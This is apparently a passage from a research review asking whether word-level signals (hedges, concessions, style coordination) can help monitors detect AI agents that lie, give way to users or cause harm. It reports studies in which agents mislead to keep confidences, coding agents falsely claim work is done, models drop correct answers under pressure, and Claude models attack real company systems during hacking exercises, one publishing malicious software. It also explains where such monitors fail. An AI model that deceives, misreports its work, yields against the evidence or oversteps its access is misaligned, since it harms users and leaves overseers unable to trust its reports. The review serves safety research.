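The lies most relevant to monitoring are those a model tells without being asked to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, used activation probes on one Llama model to test whether instructed lies are a good substitute. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98 percent accurate on instructed ones, while accuracy in the other direction was at most 89 percent. When the probes also had to classify the type of lie, those trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications. These results concern the model's internal states, but they are a reason to doubt that word counts from RogueAI would apply to spontaneous lies.

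*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gave agents a reason to mislead without instructing them to. In a simulated company, agents had to divide up work on behalf of employees. Two employees had privately told friends they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them. Their agents had instructions to keep such confidences, and another agent kept pressing them to justify their preferences.

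Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 misled the others. Of these, 41 made false claims, and 20 of those had acknowledged in their private reasoning that the claim was false. The other 66 used only true statements, but presented a minor consideration as their real reason. Eight of the 41 false claims were complete inventions. Most began with something true, such as an employee's past projects, and drew a conclusion that the agent's own information contradicted.

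Taraz and colleagues describe the explanations as "plausible and professional in tone". They didn't count words, but the behaviour they report suggests that RogueAI's signs could point to the wrong agents. Most of the 28 agents that did not deceive avoided factual statements and declined to explain themselves, while the deceptive agents offered reasons. A monitor that treated evasiveness as a sign of lying might flag the agents that were keeping a secret honestly.

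False reports by coding agents also seem to sound confident. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 percent). In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. Typical wording included "Done" and "All changes are in place". In one case, an agent had passed 225 tests but uploaded its changes to the wrong place.

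The researchers checked these claims against the record of the work and didn't try to establish what the agent believed, so some were probably honest mistakes. Still, the examples fit the earlier suggestion that agents leave out words such as "except" when they falsely report success. The 435 labelled reports would allow a first test. Researchers could match reports that contain false claims with reports that don't, by model and task, and then count the exclusive words and hedges in each group.

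That test may find little. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents oversell incomplete work, and it suggests that training may reward the appearance of completion without reliably checking that the work was done. A model trained this way would learn to write "Done" whether or not it had finished, so its true and false reports could have the same style.

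## Models that abandon a correct answer: hedges and phrases of concession

In a multiple-choice test, it is easy to see when a model gives in to a challenge, because anyone can compare its answers before and after. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on seven models in *Who Flips?* and counted certain words in both answers. Some of those words accompany a change of answer, while others come before it and could therefore serve as an early warning.

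### Challenging a correct answer

The questions came from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The researchers had a model write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. In a new session, the model answered the question without seeing that argument. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument, introduced as reasoning that supported another choice, and asked the question again. They left out remarks such as "I think you're wrong" to measure the effect of an argument separately from the effect of a person disagreeing.

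The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned a correct answer in 17.5 percent of cases. GPT-5.1 did so in 23.4 percent, and the small Llama-3.1-8B in 97.3 percent. All seven models ran with their reasoning modes switched off, which may have made them easier to sway. Feng, Chen and colleagues found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that reasoning before answering generally makes models less likely to side with a mistaken user.

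Some of these changes may be reasonable updates rather than capitulation, because the argument could persuade a model that was unsure of its answer. The final request, "Given this new reasoning, what is then the correct answer?", may also have contributed, since its wording could imply that the answer should change.

Nikeghbal and colleagues then searched the answers for words and phrases from several lists. One list contained concessions such as "you are right" and "I was wrong", another contained phrases of resistance such as "I disagree" and "I maintain", and a third contained hedges such as "perhaps".

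| Feature | Where it appeared | When it was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Concession phrases | Second answer | When the model gave way (about six times as many) |
| Resistance phrases | Second answer | When the model held firm |
| Length | Second answer | When the model held firm (about 1,800 characters against 1,150) |
| Hedges, relative to length | First answer | When the model later gave way |
| Length | First answer | When the model later gave way |

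### Concessions describe the change

The sixfold difference in concession phrases understates the contrast, because the answers in which models gave way were also shorter. Per character, they contained about nine times as many concessions. But by the time a model writes "I was wrong", it is already giving its new answer, so an observer learns nothing from the phrase that they couldn't learn by comparing the two answers.

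The timing could be more useful with an agent. If the agent in the backups example replies "You're right, I was mistaken" and then issues the command to delete, the concession comes before the deletion, though after the agent has begun to give in. Software could hold the command until someone had looked at it. The concession would give a few seconds' warning at most, and an agent that went straight to the command would give none.

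A more serious problem is that users are often right, and an agent that accepts a valid correction also writes "you're right". Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only arguments for wrong answers, so their sixfold ratio compares conceding with keeping the original answer. It doesn't show whether concession phrases can distinguish a bad concession from a good one. Suppose users challenge an agent 100 times and are right 90 times. If the agent concedes in all 90 of those cases and in 3 of the other 10, an alarm triggered by concession phrases would go off 93 times, and 90 of those alarms would be false.

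### Hedges came earlier, but how much do they tell?

The hedges in the first answer are more interesting because the model wrote them before it was challenged. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a model's commitment to its first answer is associated with how stable that answer is. They report a correlation and don't claim that hedging causes a model to abandon its answer.

The difference in hedging was statistically significant (p < 0.005), but it could still be very small. About 11,500 first answers qualified for a challenge. If they were split evenly between the two groups, a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations would be significant at that level. A monitor relying on that difference would have an AUROC of about 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing. The real difference may well be larger, but significance alone doesn't show that hedges are a useful warning.

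The list of hedges is also crude. It includes "but", "however", "while" and "although", which mark a contrast and often express no doubt. A model certain of its answer may still write that option B looks tempting but confuses two terms. The program also matches strings of letters rather than whole words, so it finds "though" inside "thought" and "but" inside "distribution". A confident answer about statistical distributions could therefore be scored as heavily hedged. The word "distribution" is common in econometrics, which was among the ten subjects in which models abandoned correct answers most often.

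Each first answer faced up to 24 challenges, one for each combination of three wrong options, four argument lengths and two ways of introducing the argument. In one of the two introductions, the researchers told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. Every model gave way more often with this introduction, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. The first answers and the arguments were the same with both introductions, so hedging can't explain the increase.

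### A hard question or a yielding model

Even if hedges predict a change of answer, they may only show that the question was hard. Suppose a model is choosing between two options and meets an argument for the one it didn't pick. It judges that the argument is three times as likely to appear if that option is correct as if it is wrong. If the model is 95 percent confident in its own answer, the argument lowers the odds in favour of that answer from 19:1 to about 6:1, and the model should keep it. If the model is only 60 percent confident, the odds fall from 1.5:1 to 0.5:1, and it should switch. The model gives the argument the same weight in both cases. It would probably hedge more in the second case, but the hedge would reflect uncertainty about the question rather than a special tendency to yield.

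The results by subject are consistent with this explanation. Models gave way in 20.9 percent of elementary mathematics cases and 80.8 percent of moral disputes. A hedge such as "it could be argued" is also more appropriate in a moral dispute than in long division. Hedges could therefore predict giving way across the whole test without predicting it within any one subject.

The mix of models could have a similar effect. The comparison of hedges appears to pool all seven models, and the published rates imply that the two Llama models produced over 40 percent of the abandoned answers but under 10 percent of the kept ones. If Llama models generally hedge more than the others, hedging would seem to predict capitulation even if it only indicated which model was answering. When models argued against one another, the identity of the challenged model explained 77 percent of the variance in how often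 answers changed, compared with 12 percent for the source of the argument and 9 percent for the subject. Hedges may therefore add little information for an operator who already knows which model is running.

One control is to measure how often the model answers correctly when nobody is pressing it. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, a study of small reasoning models, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) asked each question ten times in a neutral setting and kept only those that the model answered correctly more than half the time. This removes questions the model can't answer, but it treats six correct answers out of ten the same as ten out of ten. To test hedges, researchers would need to compare questions that the model answered correctly equally often in the neutral setting.

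For a stricter control, researchers could sample many first answers from one model to one question, keep the correct ones, and follow each with the same wrong argument. If the model abandoned its hedged answers more often than its unhedged ones, the question's difficulty could not explain the difference. Nikeghbal and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they set each model to produce its single most likely answer every time.

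Researchers could also delete the hedges from a model's first answer, leave everything else in place, and then challenge the answer. The hedges would be part of the cause if the model gave way less often, and only a sign that it was likely to give way if the rate stayed the same.

A model that yields easily should also abandon correct answers to questions it gets right every time. Hedges would be least useful for predicting this on such questions, because the model has little reason to hedge when a question is easy. They are nearly useless for Llama-3.1-8B in any case, since it abandoned almost every answer, hedged or not.

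### How well hedges track confidence

The argument about hard questions assumes that a model hedges when it is unsure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. A model may use "perhaps" differently from a person, so they checked only whether it uses the word consistently.

The study estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having the model answer the same question several more times and calculating the share of those answers that did not contradict the sentence. The value of a hedge was the average confidence of all the sentences that contained it. For example, if a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, "I think" would have a value of 0.7 for that model on that set of questions.

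These values carried over fairly well to new questions from the same set, with an average error for each model between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set of questions, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. Even the smaller errors are less impressive than they look, because the values of different hedges were so close together that a guess near the average would often have been nearly right whichever hedge the model used.

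For most models, hedges ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to another, with an average correlation between rankings of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But much of this agreement came from including "no hedge" as one of the expressions. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For many models, then, the presence of a hedge is informative but the choice between "perhaps" and "it is likely" adds little, so giving hedges different weights would do little to improve a monitor.

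The value of a hedge also depended on how hard the questions were. For seven of the models, it correlated with the model's accuracy on a set of questions at above 0.6. The same "perhaps" tended to accompany more confidence on easy sets than on hard ones, so a threshold tuned on one kind of task may not suit another. The system prompt had told the models to hedge when they were uncertain, and agents without that instruction may hedge less consistently.

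A hedge is an imperfect sign of low confidence, and low confidence is an imperfect sign that a model will abandon its answer. If each of these two correlations were 0.5, and nothing else connected hedging with abandoning an answer, the correlation between hedging and abandoning an answer would be only 0.25. Users should also want an agent to hedge when it is unsure, so a monitor that treated hedges as a sign of weakness would flag some good behaviour.

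### Giving way inside the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor can examine that reasoning too. *Looking Again* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence, in the reasoning of five models that can interpret images. The models read clocks, judged pathology images, solved mathematics problems with figures, and answered questions about photographs designed to reveal racial stereotypes.

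The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then had a user assert a wrong answer. A bare statement such as "The answer is X" was the most effective, changing 58 percent of answers on average when it came with the question. Users who said they were absolutely convinced changed only 24 percent. The forcefulness of the user's language therefore did not reliably predict how often the models changed their answers.

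A panel of language models identified where the reasoning first moved towards the user's answer, which depended heavily on the task. With clocks, 86 to 100 percent of the shifts began when the model described the image, so the model reported seeing the time the user had suggested. With the stereotype questions, 64 to 100 percent began when the model mentioned the user's belief. The pathology and mathematics questions produced a mixture.

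When the question included a wrong answer, GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often began to give way while discussing the user's belief, whereas the other three models most often did so while describing the image. When the user challenged an answer the model had already given, all five more often began to give way with an expression of doubt.

These locations are uncertain. Three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. They agreed closely with one another and with the panel about whether the reasoning was sycophantic, but much less about where the shift began. Cohen's kappa for where it began was between 0.28 and 0.48 across these comparisons, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

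Hard questions are a problem here as well, especially with the pathology images, where models abandoned correct answers most often. Those questions had yes-or-no answers, and the researchers selected each one based on a single correct response. If a model knew 30 percent of the answers and guessed the rest, it would get 65 percent right, and more than half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Abandoning a guess is a much smaller failure than abandoning an answer the model knew.

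Islam and colleagues also searched the reasoning for 57 phrases they called hedges, and for sentences with a similar meaning. The list was very broad. It included doubts such as "I may have been wrong", promises to look at the image again, and outright concessions such as "I stand corrected". A sentence counted as a match if its embedding was close enough to that of a phrase on the list.

When the user challenged an earlier answer, a typical category of phrase appeared in about 45 percent of sycophantic reasoning and 36 percent of the rest. If half of all cases were sycophantic, finding such a phrase would raise the probability of sycophancy from 50 percent to about 56 percent. Even this estimate may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the matching threshold that made the gap largest. When the question included the wrong answer, the gap was close to zero. The gap was surprisingly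 small, given that some of the phrases explicitly mark a change of answer.

The averages hide differences between the models. When they gave way, some tended to say that they had looked at the image again, and others that they had reconsidered their reasoning. One model changed its answers with almost no language that the program could recognise as a hedge. A monitor tuned to the other models' phrases would miss these changes, and an operator who saw few alarms might conclude that this model was the least likely of the five to give way.

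Duszenko and colleagues located the change more precisely. Their questions came from school science tests, and the user first mentioned a personal connection to the topic. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it 20 times. They counted a sentence as committing the model to the user's answer if the share of correct answers dropped by at least 50 percentage points after it, for example from 16 out of 20 to 6.

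In one case, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested the wrong answer to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. The model favoured the correct answer until its fifth sentence, where it mentioned the tsunami and said it was "leaning towards" the user's answer. That sentence contains no apology, and the list of hedges in *Who Flips?* doesn't include "leaning towards" or anything like it.

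In the Llama-based model they examined most closely, such sentences clustered between 5 and 15 percent of the way through the reasoning. That leaves a monitor time before the final answer, but little text in which to count words. In 1,000 words of reasoning, the model would have written only 50 to 150 by then, so the monitor would have to recognise the particular sentence.

Reasoning can also hide a model's switch to the user's answer. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning made models less sycophantic overall, but some models used inconsistent logic to build deceptive justifications for the user's answer. A model can present the user's view as its own conclusion without writing "you are right".

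### Apologies that concede nothing

Conversely, a model can use deferential words without deferring. In *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models played cooperative games in which each player had information the other could not see. In the chess task, each player saw a different position from the same game, and the two had to work out which came first.

In one conversation between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first player had a white bishop on G4, and the second player had reported a black bishop there. The first player said this was impossible, but it was wrong, because the two boards showed different moments in the game. The second player apologised and said it had misspoken, although it hadn't, and then repeated that its black bishop was on G4.

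Some form of the word "apology" appeared in 19.6 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's eight-turn chess conversations, but very rarely in those of the other models. Human players apologised in 6.8 percent of conversations in an earlier picture-matching game.

To find out whether the Gemini models also deferred in substance, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for moments when one player proposed a solution without committing to it. The other player was far more likely to accept a correct proposal than a wrong one. Of the proposals that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 95 percent were correct, compared with 91.4 percent of its final answers overall. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted wrong proposals about as often as chance would predict, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted them more often than chance.

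The list of concessions in *Who Flips?* would not flag the bishop conversation, but only because it includes "I apologize" and not "my apologies", which is what the player wrote. A flag would have been a false alarm, because the player said the bishop was on G4 in both messages and so had not given way. Polite disagreement can cause the same error, as when an agent writes "good point" and then explains why it still won't delete the files. Comparing the agent's claims before and after the challenge would be a more reliable check.

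## Accommodation: when a model's style moves towards its user's

An agent that defers to its user might start to sound like the user, even if it never writes "you're right". People in conversation tend to pick up each other's style, which the psychologist Howard Giles's communication accommodation theory explains as a way of managing social distance. *Not that much power* (Xu, Cole and Reitter, 2018) says that people with less power typically adapt their style to people with more, as interviewees do with interviewers and students with teachers. If agents do the same, a style that grows closer to the user's could be a sign of deference.

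### Similarity and response

Psychologists often measure accommodation with a score called linguistic style matching. For one category of words, it is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

where a and b are the two speakers' rates. If pronouns make up 8 percent of a user's words and 6 percent of an agent's, the score is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. Identical rates score 1.

The formula can't show whether either speaker influenced the other. An agent that always uses pronouns for 8 percent of its words would score 1 with this user by coincidence. *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations* (Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank, 2016) describes a more extreme case, in which Alice uses a marker in half of her messages and Bob uses it only when replying to a message that lacks it. Bob does the opposite of accommodating, but both use the marker half the time, so their score is close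 to 1.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, used a measure called coordination, which avoids this problem:

coordination = P(marker in reply, given marker in previous message) − P(marker in any reply).

Suppose a user and an agent have 100 exchanges, and 40 of the user's messages contain a quantifier such as "many" or "all". The agent uses a quantifier in 20 of its 40 replies to those messages, and in 15 of its 60 other replies. Its chance of using a quantifier is 0.50 after the user uses one and 0.35 overall, and coordination is the difference, 0.15. If the agent used quantifiers in 35 percent of its replies whatever the user wrote, coordination would be zero. Style matching, calculated from the percentages of messages that contain a quantifier (40 for the user and 35 for the agent), would be 0.93 in both cases.

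Coordination has its own weakness, which is that its range depends on how common the marker is. Doyle and colleagues show that it equals

(1 − p) × (q₁ − q₀),

where p is the share of the user's messages that contain the marker, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances of a reply containing it after a message with and without it. In the example, this is 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.15. If 95 percent of the user's messages contained an article, which is likely when messages are long, coordination on articles could not exceed 0.05. Scores for common and rare words are therefore hard to compare, and so are scores from long and short messages.

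A high score also doesn't show that the agent is responding to style. If a user asks how many files are left, the reply will probably contain a number or a quantifier because the answer is a quantity.

### Power in Wikipedia and the Supreme Court

The idea that accommodation reveals deference owes much to *Echoes of Power*, by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and his colleagues. They measured coordination on eight categories of function words in 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and Justices in 204 US Supreme Court cases.

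Wikipedia's editors coordinated more towards administrators, who can delete pages and block people, than towards ordinary editors. In court, lawyers coordinated more towards Justices than Justices did towards lawyers. Lawyers also coordinated more towards the Chief Justice than towards the other Justices (p < 0.01).

Contrary to the theory, administrators coordinated more than ordinary editors when they replied to people. Tracking editors over time showed that future administrators had already coordinated more than other editors before their election, so the habit probably reflects their personality or social skill. After promotion, they coordinated less than before and other people coordinated more towards them, both as the theory predicts.

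In the court data, lawyers also coordinated more towards Justices who went on to vote against them than towards Justices of the same rank who voted for them. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues interpret this as dependence, since a lawyer needs more from a Justice who disagrees. But a lawyer who faces a hostile Justice is trying to change the Justice's mind rather than giving way. Wikipedia's editors likewise coordinated more with people who had voted the other way in an election. These results suggest that accommodation can accompany an effort to persuade as easily as an inclination to yield. Doyle and colleagues also cite studies in which accommodation made speakers more persuasive, including one in which it led people to leave larger tips.

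Coordination was a weak signal of who has power, but it carried over between settings better than vocabulary did. Given two people of different status, a classifier that used only coordination picked the one with higher status 57.7 percent of the time on Wikipedia and 70.4 percent in court, where guessing would score 50. When the researchers trained it in one setting and tested it in the other, it scored 57.1 percent on Wikipedia and 55.0 percent in court. A classifier that used the whole vocabulary was 99.5 percent accurate in court, where phrases such as "Your Honor" identify the lawyers, but it did worse than guessing when tested in a setting it wasn't trained on.

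Power may not explain even these modest results. Xu and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that predicted whether a reply would contain a marker. The predictions were based on how often the previous message contained the marker and who had written that message. They first reproduced the stronger alignment towards powerful speakers, clearly in court and for some markers on Wikipedia. When they added the length of the previous message to the model, the effect of power disappeared on Wikipedia and reversed in court.

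They conclude that most of this alignment is automatic. Hearing a word makes it easier to produce, and the strength of this effect depends on features, such as length, that correlate with status. Their analysis doesn't cover the comparison of administrators before and after promotion, so that comparison remains the better evidence for an effect of power. But an operator who wanted to use coordination as a sign of deference would have to control for length.

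### How far models converge on their users

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 Llama and Gemma models take over one side of 2,707 existing English conversations, drawn from dialogues for language learners, film scripts and radio interviews. Each model saw at least five turns before writing its first reply, which was limited to 40 tokens. The researchers could then compare that reply with what a person had said at the same point, and with a random line from another conversation.

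The models' replies matched the previous turn's use of function words better than random lines did in 44 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, based on a style-matching score averaged over nine categories. They matched the previous turn more closely than the human reply did in 62.5 percent of combinations for length and 79.2 percent for reuse of its words, but in only 10 to 56 percent for individual categories of function words.

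Some of that match was only similarity. For example, a customer says, "I will take ten." A person replies by asking whether the customer wants to add "some baby's breath", while a Llama model replies, "Do you want them delivered?" Neither the customer nor the model uses a quantifier, so the model appears to converge more than the person does. But Blevins and colleagues found that this model used fewer quantifiers than people did whether or not the previous turn contained one.

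*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) later applied the coordination measure to real conversations between ChatGPT and its users in eight languages. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old. The table shows the English results, from 5,000 conversations, next to results from two collections of conversations between people.

| Coordination on | ChatGPT towards users | Users towards ChatGPT | People towards people |
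|---|---|---|---|
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 to 0.012 |
| Common nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.103 to 0.132 |

ChatGPT's average score for function words was about twice its users', and it also scored higher than they did in the other seven languages. The users' scores were close to those of people talking to each other. Blevins concludes that models converge far too much, but that people treat a model much as they would another person.

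Differences in message length complicate this comparison. Coordination can also be written as a covariance (how much more often the marker appears in both messages than chance would produce) divided by the share of first messages that contain the marker. ChatGPT usually writes more than its users, so more of its messages contain any given marker. If a marker appears in 90 percent of ChatGPT's messages and 45 percent of its users', ChatGPT's score will be twice as high as theirs even when the covariance is the same in both directions. The gap for function words is about that large, so base rates could explain much of it. The comparison with human conversations has a similar problem, because an exchange with ChatGPT averaged about 430 tokens, compared with about 40 in the technical support chats and 28 in the everyday dialogues.

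The high score for negations is also a reason for caution. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues left negations out of their study because they are sparse and seem to carry meaning. If a user writes, "Don't touch the payroll files," the replies "I won't" and "I don't agree" both count as coordination, though the first accepts the instruction and the second objects to it.

If models became more deferential during a conversation, and coordination reflected this, coordination should rise from turn to turn. Blevins found no consistent trend. Only 10 of 32 tests were significant, and some of those trends rose while others fell. Blevins notes that steady coordination could still make two speakers' styles more alike over time. According to Blevins, *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) found a similar gap between model and user in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o. Users in that study converged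 more over time, but only in their personal pronouns.

Convergence in style may not be universal either. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026) examined 148,484 conversations with AI systems from mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that meaning converged about 77 percent of the time, but language diverged about 57 percent of the time. Differences in language, models or measures could each explain the contrast with ChatGPT.

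### Continuing a pattern without giving way

A language model can converge on its user without deferring, because its basic training teaches it to continue text consistently. Blevins and colleagues suggest this as the main cause of convergence, and their comparison of training stages supports it. Half of their models were pretrained only to predict text. The other half were versions of the same models that had also been instruction-tuned, or trained to answer requests. The pretrained-only models generally converged more on function words, although nobody had trained them to please a user. Larger models converged slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not significant.

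On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it was replacing more than those of the person it was answering, and the same was true of human replies. One would expect this from a program that continues each speaker's pattern.

Whether assistant training increases or reduces convergence depends on the measure. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the replies to the language learners' dialogues by breaking each sentence into grammatical rules, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and counting how many of the previous turn's rules the reply reused. Instruction-tuned models reused 19 to 26 percent, and pretrained models reused 14 to 17 percent.

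But the instruction-tuned models also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations, because their replies contained more grammatical structure. Their extra overlap with the real previous turn was smaller than that of the pretrained models. Among replies with the same number of grammatical rules, instruction tuning reduced the odds of reusing a given rule by about 40 percent. A monitor based on total overlap would therefore rate instruction-tuned models as more accommodating than pretrained ones, while a monitor that adjusted for reply size would rate them as less accommodating. Eberstadt warns that even the comparison with unrelated turns can't separate grammar from topic.

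Convergence and deference can occur separately, as an invented exchange shows. A user writes about some backups, "You should just delete them, because they aren't doing anything for us." If the agent replies, "Backups deleted," it has deferred without using any function words. If it replies, "I shouldn't delete them, because they are feeding the payroll job," it has refused while matching the user's use of pronouns, auxiliary verbs, a conjunction and negation.

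A drop in similarity isn't a reliable sign of good behaviour either, since the insiders in the simulated office came to write less like their co-workers while they were leaking information.

### Firm disagreement in a receptive style

An agent can also move towards its user by acknowledging the user's view, hedging its own claims and stressing points of agreement. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that researchers often mistake it for deference. The paper separates how a model engages with the user from whether it keeps its own judgment, which gives four combinations. The replies below apply them to the backups example.

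| | Keeps its judgment | Gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | "You're right that we need the space, and I may be missing something, but the payroll job seems to use these, so I would keep them." | "I can see why you want them gone. I'll delete them." |
| Dismissive | "No. The payroll job uses them." | "Deleted." |

A list of hedges and concessions would flag the receptive refusal and miss the reply "Deleted."

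Isley and colleagues tested the overlap between receptiveness and social sycophancy on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose top comment said the poster had behaved badly, and used a language model to rewrite those comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of the rewrites, but the rewrites scored much higher on existing measures of social sycophancy, which count signs of excessive approval such as validation and indirectness.

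Receptiveness and social sycophancy had a correlation of 0.64 across human and model responses. Some of this follows from the definitions, because validation and positivity count towards both. But the overlap matters in practice because people value receptiveness. In an experiment with 200 participants, receptive rewrites of human comments scored 1.5 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.13 points for model comments, which were presumably more polite to begin with.

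However, a receptive style and deference aren't fully independent. Isley and colleagues found that simply telling a model to be more receptive could also make it more deferential. They avoided this by first anchoring the model to its own independent judgment. A receptive style may therefore make deference somewhat more likely, depending on how a developer produced it, but it is poor evidence that a particular reply is deferential.

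### Looking for convergence and yielding together

No published study appears to have measured function-word coordination and yielding in the same conversations. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) came close, measuring both in the same models but in separate conversations. Six models played 14 pairs of roles with unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher. In the conversations that tested yielding, one agent tried to persuade the other or made a harmful request.

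Their measure of coordination differs from the one above. For each of eight categories of function words, they checked whether an agent's rate of use was closer to the norm for its partner's role than to the norm for its own. The score is the number of categories in which the rate was closer to the partner's norm, so an agent that ignored its partner might score about 4 by chance.

Agents in the low-status role scored between 6.6 and 7.1 in the four open models, compared with 4.0 in GPT-4.1 and 4.2 in GPT-5. High-status agents scored slightly lower, but the difference was not significant, so the models did not clearly reproduce the human pattern of coordinating more with powerful people. Some models did reproduce the pronoun pattern. For example, "I" words made up 1.15 percent of GPT-5's words in low-status roles and 0.77 percent in high-status ones.

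Coordination scores poorly predicted how often a model yielded. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5 had very different scores in the low-status role (7.1 and 4.2), but high-status persuaders convinced them almost equally often, in 18.5 and 18.2 percent of conversations. The two models also complied with harmful requests from high-status agents at similar rates, 7.9 and 7.4 percent.

Coordination and yielding also moved in opposite directions as conversations went on. Between the fifth and fifteenth turns, the low-status coordination score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.7 to 7.1, while the success rate of high-status persuaders fell from 26.6 to 24.6 percent and compliance with high-status requests fell from 9.0 to 8.5 percent. These changes are small, but they don't support the idea that coordination tracks deference.

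Instructions also affected persuasion and coordination differently. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 not to let status influence how easily it was persuaded, the success rate of high-status persuaders fell from 18.2 percent to 1.8 percent. When they told it to show no coordination, its coordination score rose slightly, from 4.2 to 4.8. If this holds for other models, an operator could largely stop a model from yielding to status and see no change in its coordination.

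Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured yielding and style in the same replies, but did not measure coordination. They gave seven models Reddit posts in which people described their own behaviour or opinions. Each model first judged a post as if a stranger had written it, then replied to it as if the user had. When replying to posts about behaviour, the models withheld between 27.7 and 46.3 percent of the critical judgments they had made about the stranger.

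In the replies about opinions, models hedged more when they disagreed with the user than when they agreed. They used words of certainty, such as "definitely", most when they agreed or avoided taking a position. A monitor that treated hedges as a sign of deference would therefore tend to flag replies in which the model disagreed.

Li and colleagues also compared the emotions in each post with those in the reply. The emotions differed most when the model took no position, which the researchers regard as an evasive form of sycophancy. But the researchers grouped replies by the position they expressed, not by whether the model had changed its judgment, and emotional tone may behave differently from function words.

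A direct test would need long conversations. If exchanges are independent and occur at the rates in the quantifier example, the standard error of coordination is about 0.06 after 100 exchanges and 0.18 after ten. Averaging nine unrelated categories would reduce the error after ten exchanges to about 0.06, nearly as large as ChatGPT's average score of 0.068. An agent may receive one instruction from its user and then work through dozens of tool results, so a single run would rarely contain enough exchanges. Researchers would have to pool many runs, which could show whether coordination and yielding are related but would not warn an operator about any particular run.

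## The agent incidents of 2026: what the agents wrote around harmful acts

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real companies during tests of their hacking skills. Investigators have since published long accounts of what the agents wrote before and during the break-ins, so we can now ask whether an agent's stance shows in its text before real harm, as well as before a lie in a game or a wrong quiz answer. An agent might state outright what it is about to do, which an attentive reader would catch, or its style might shift in a way that only counting would reveal. The accounts contain many explicit statements, but nobody appears to have published counts of function words, hedges or similar markers for any of these transcripts.

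### Four break-ins without concealment

In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents. In each, the model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet reachable. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

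| Model | What it wrote about the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but belonged to the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
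| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | It used up its token budget, after eight attempts to give up |

(The assessment leaves out an incident that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.)

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, so a marker of deception would have had nothing to detect. Deference doesn't describe the models' behavior well either. They held on to their instructions' claim that there was no internet, but Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. As with the payroll job and the out-of-date log, harm didn't require any of the three stances.

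Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, is the hardest case to classify. It wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet", and one step later it decided that the internet was probably simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the run, the model had said that 1 percent of it did.

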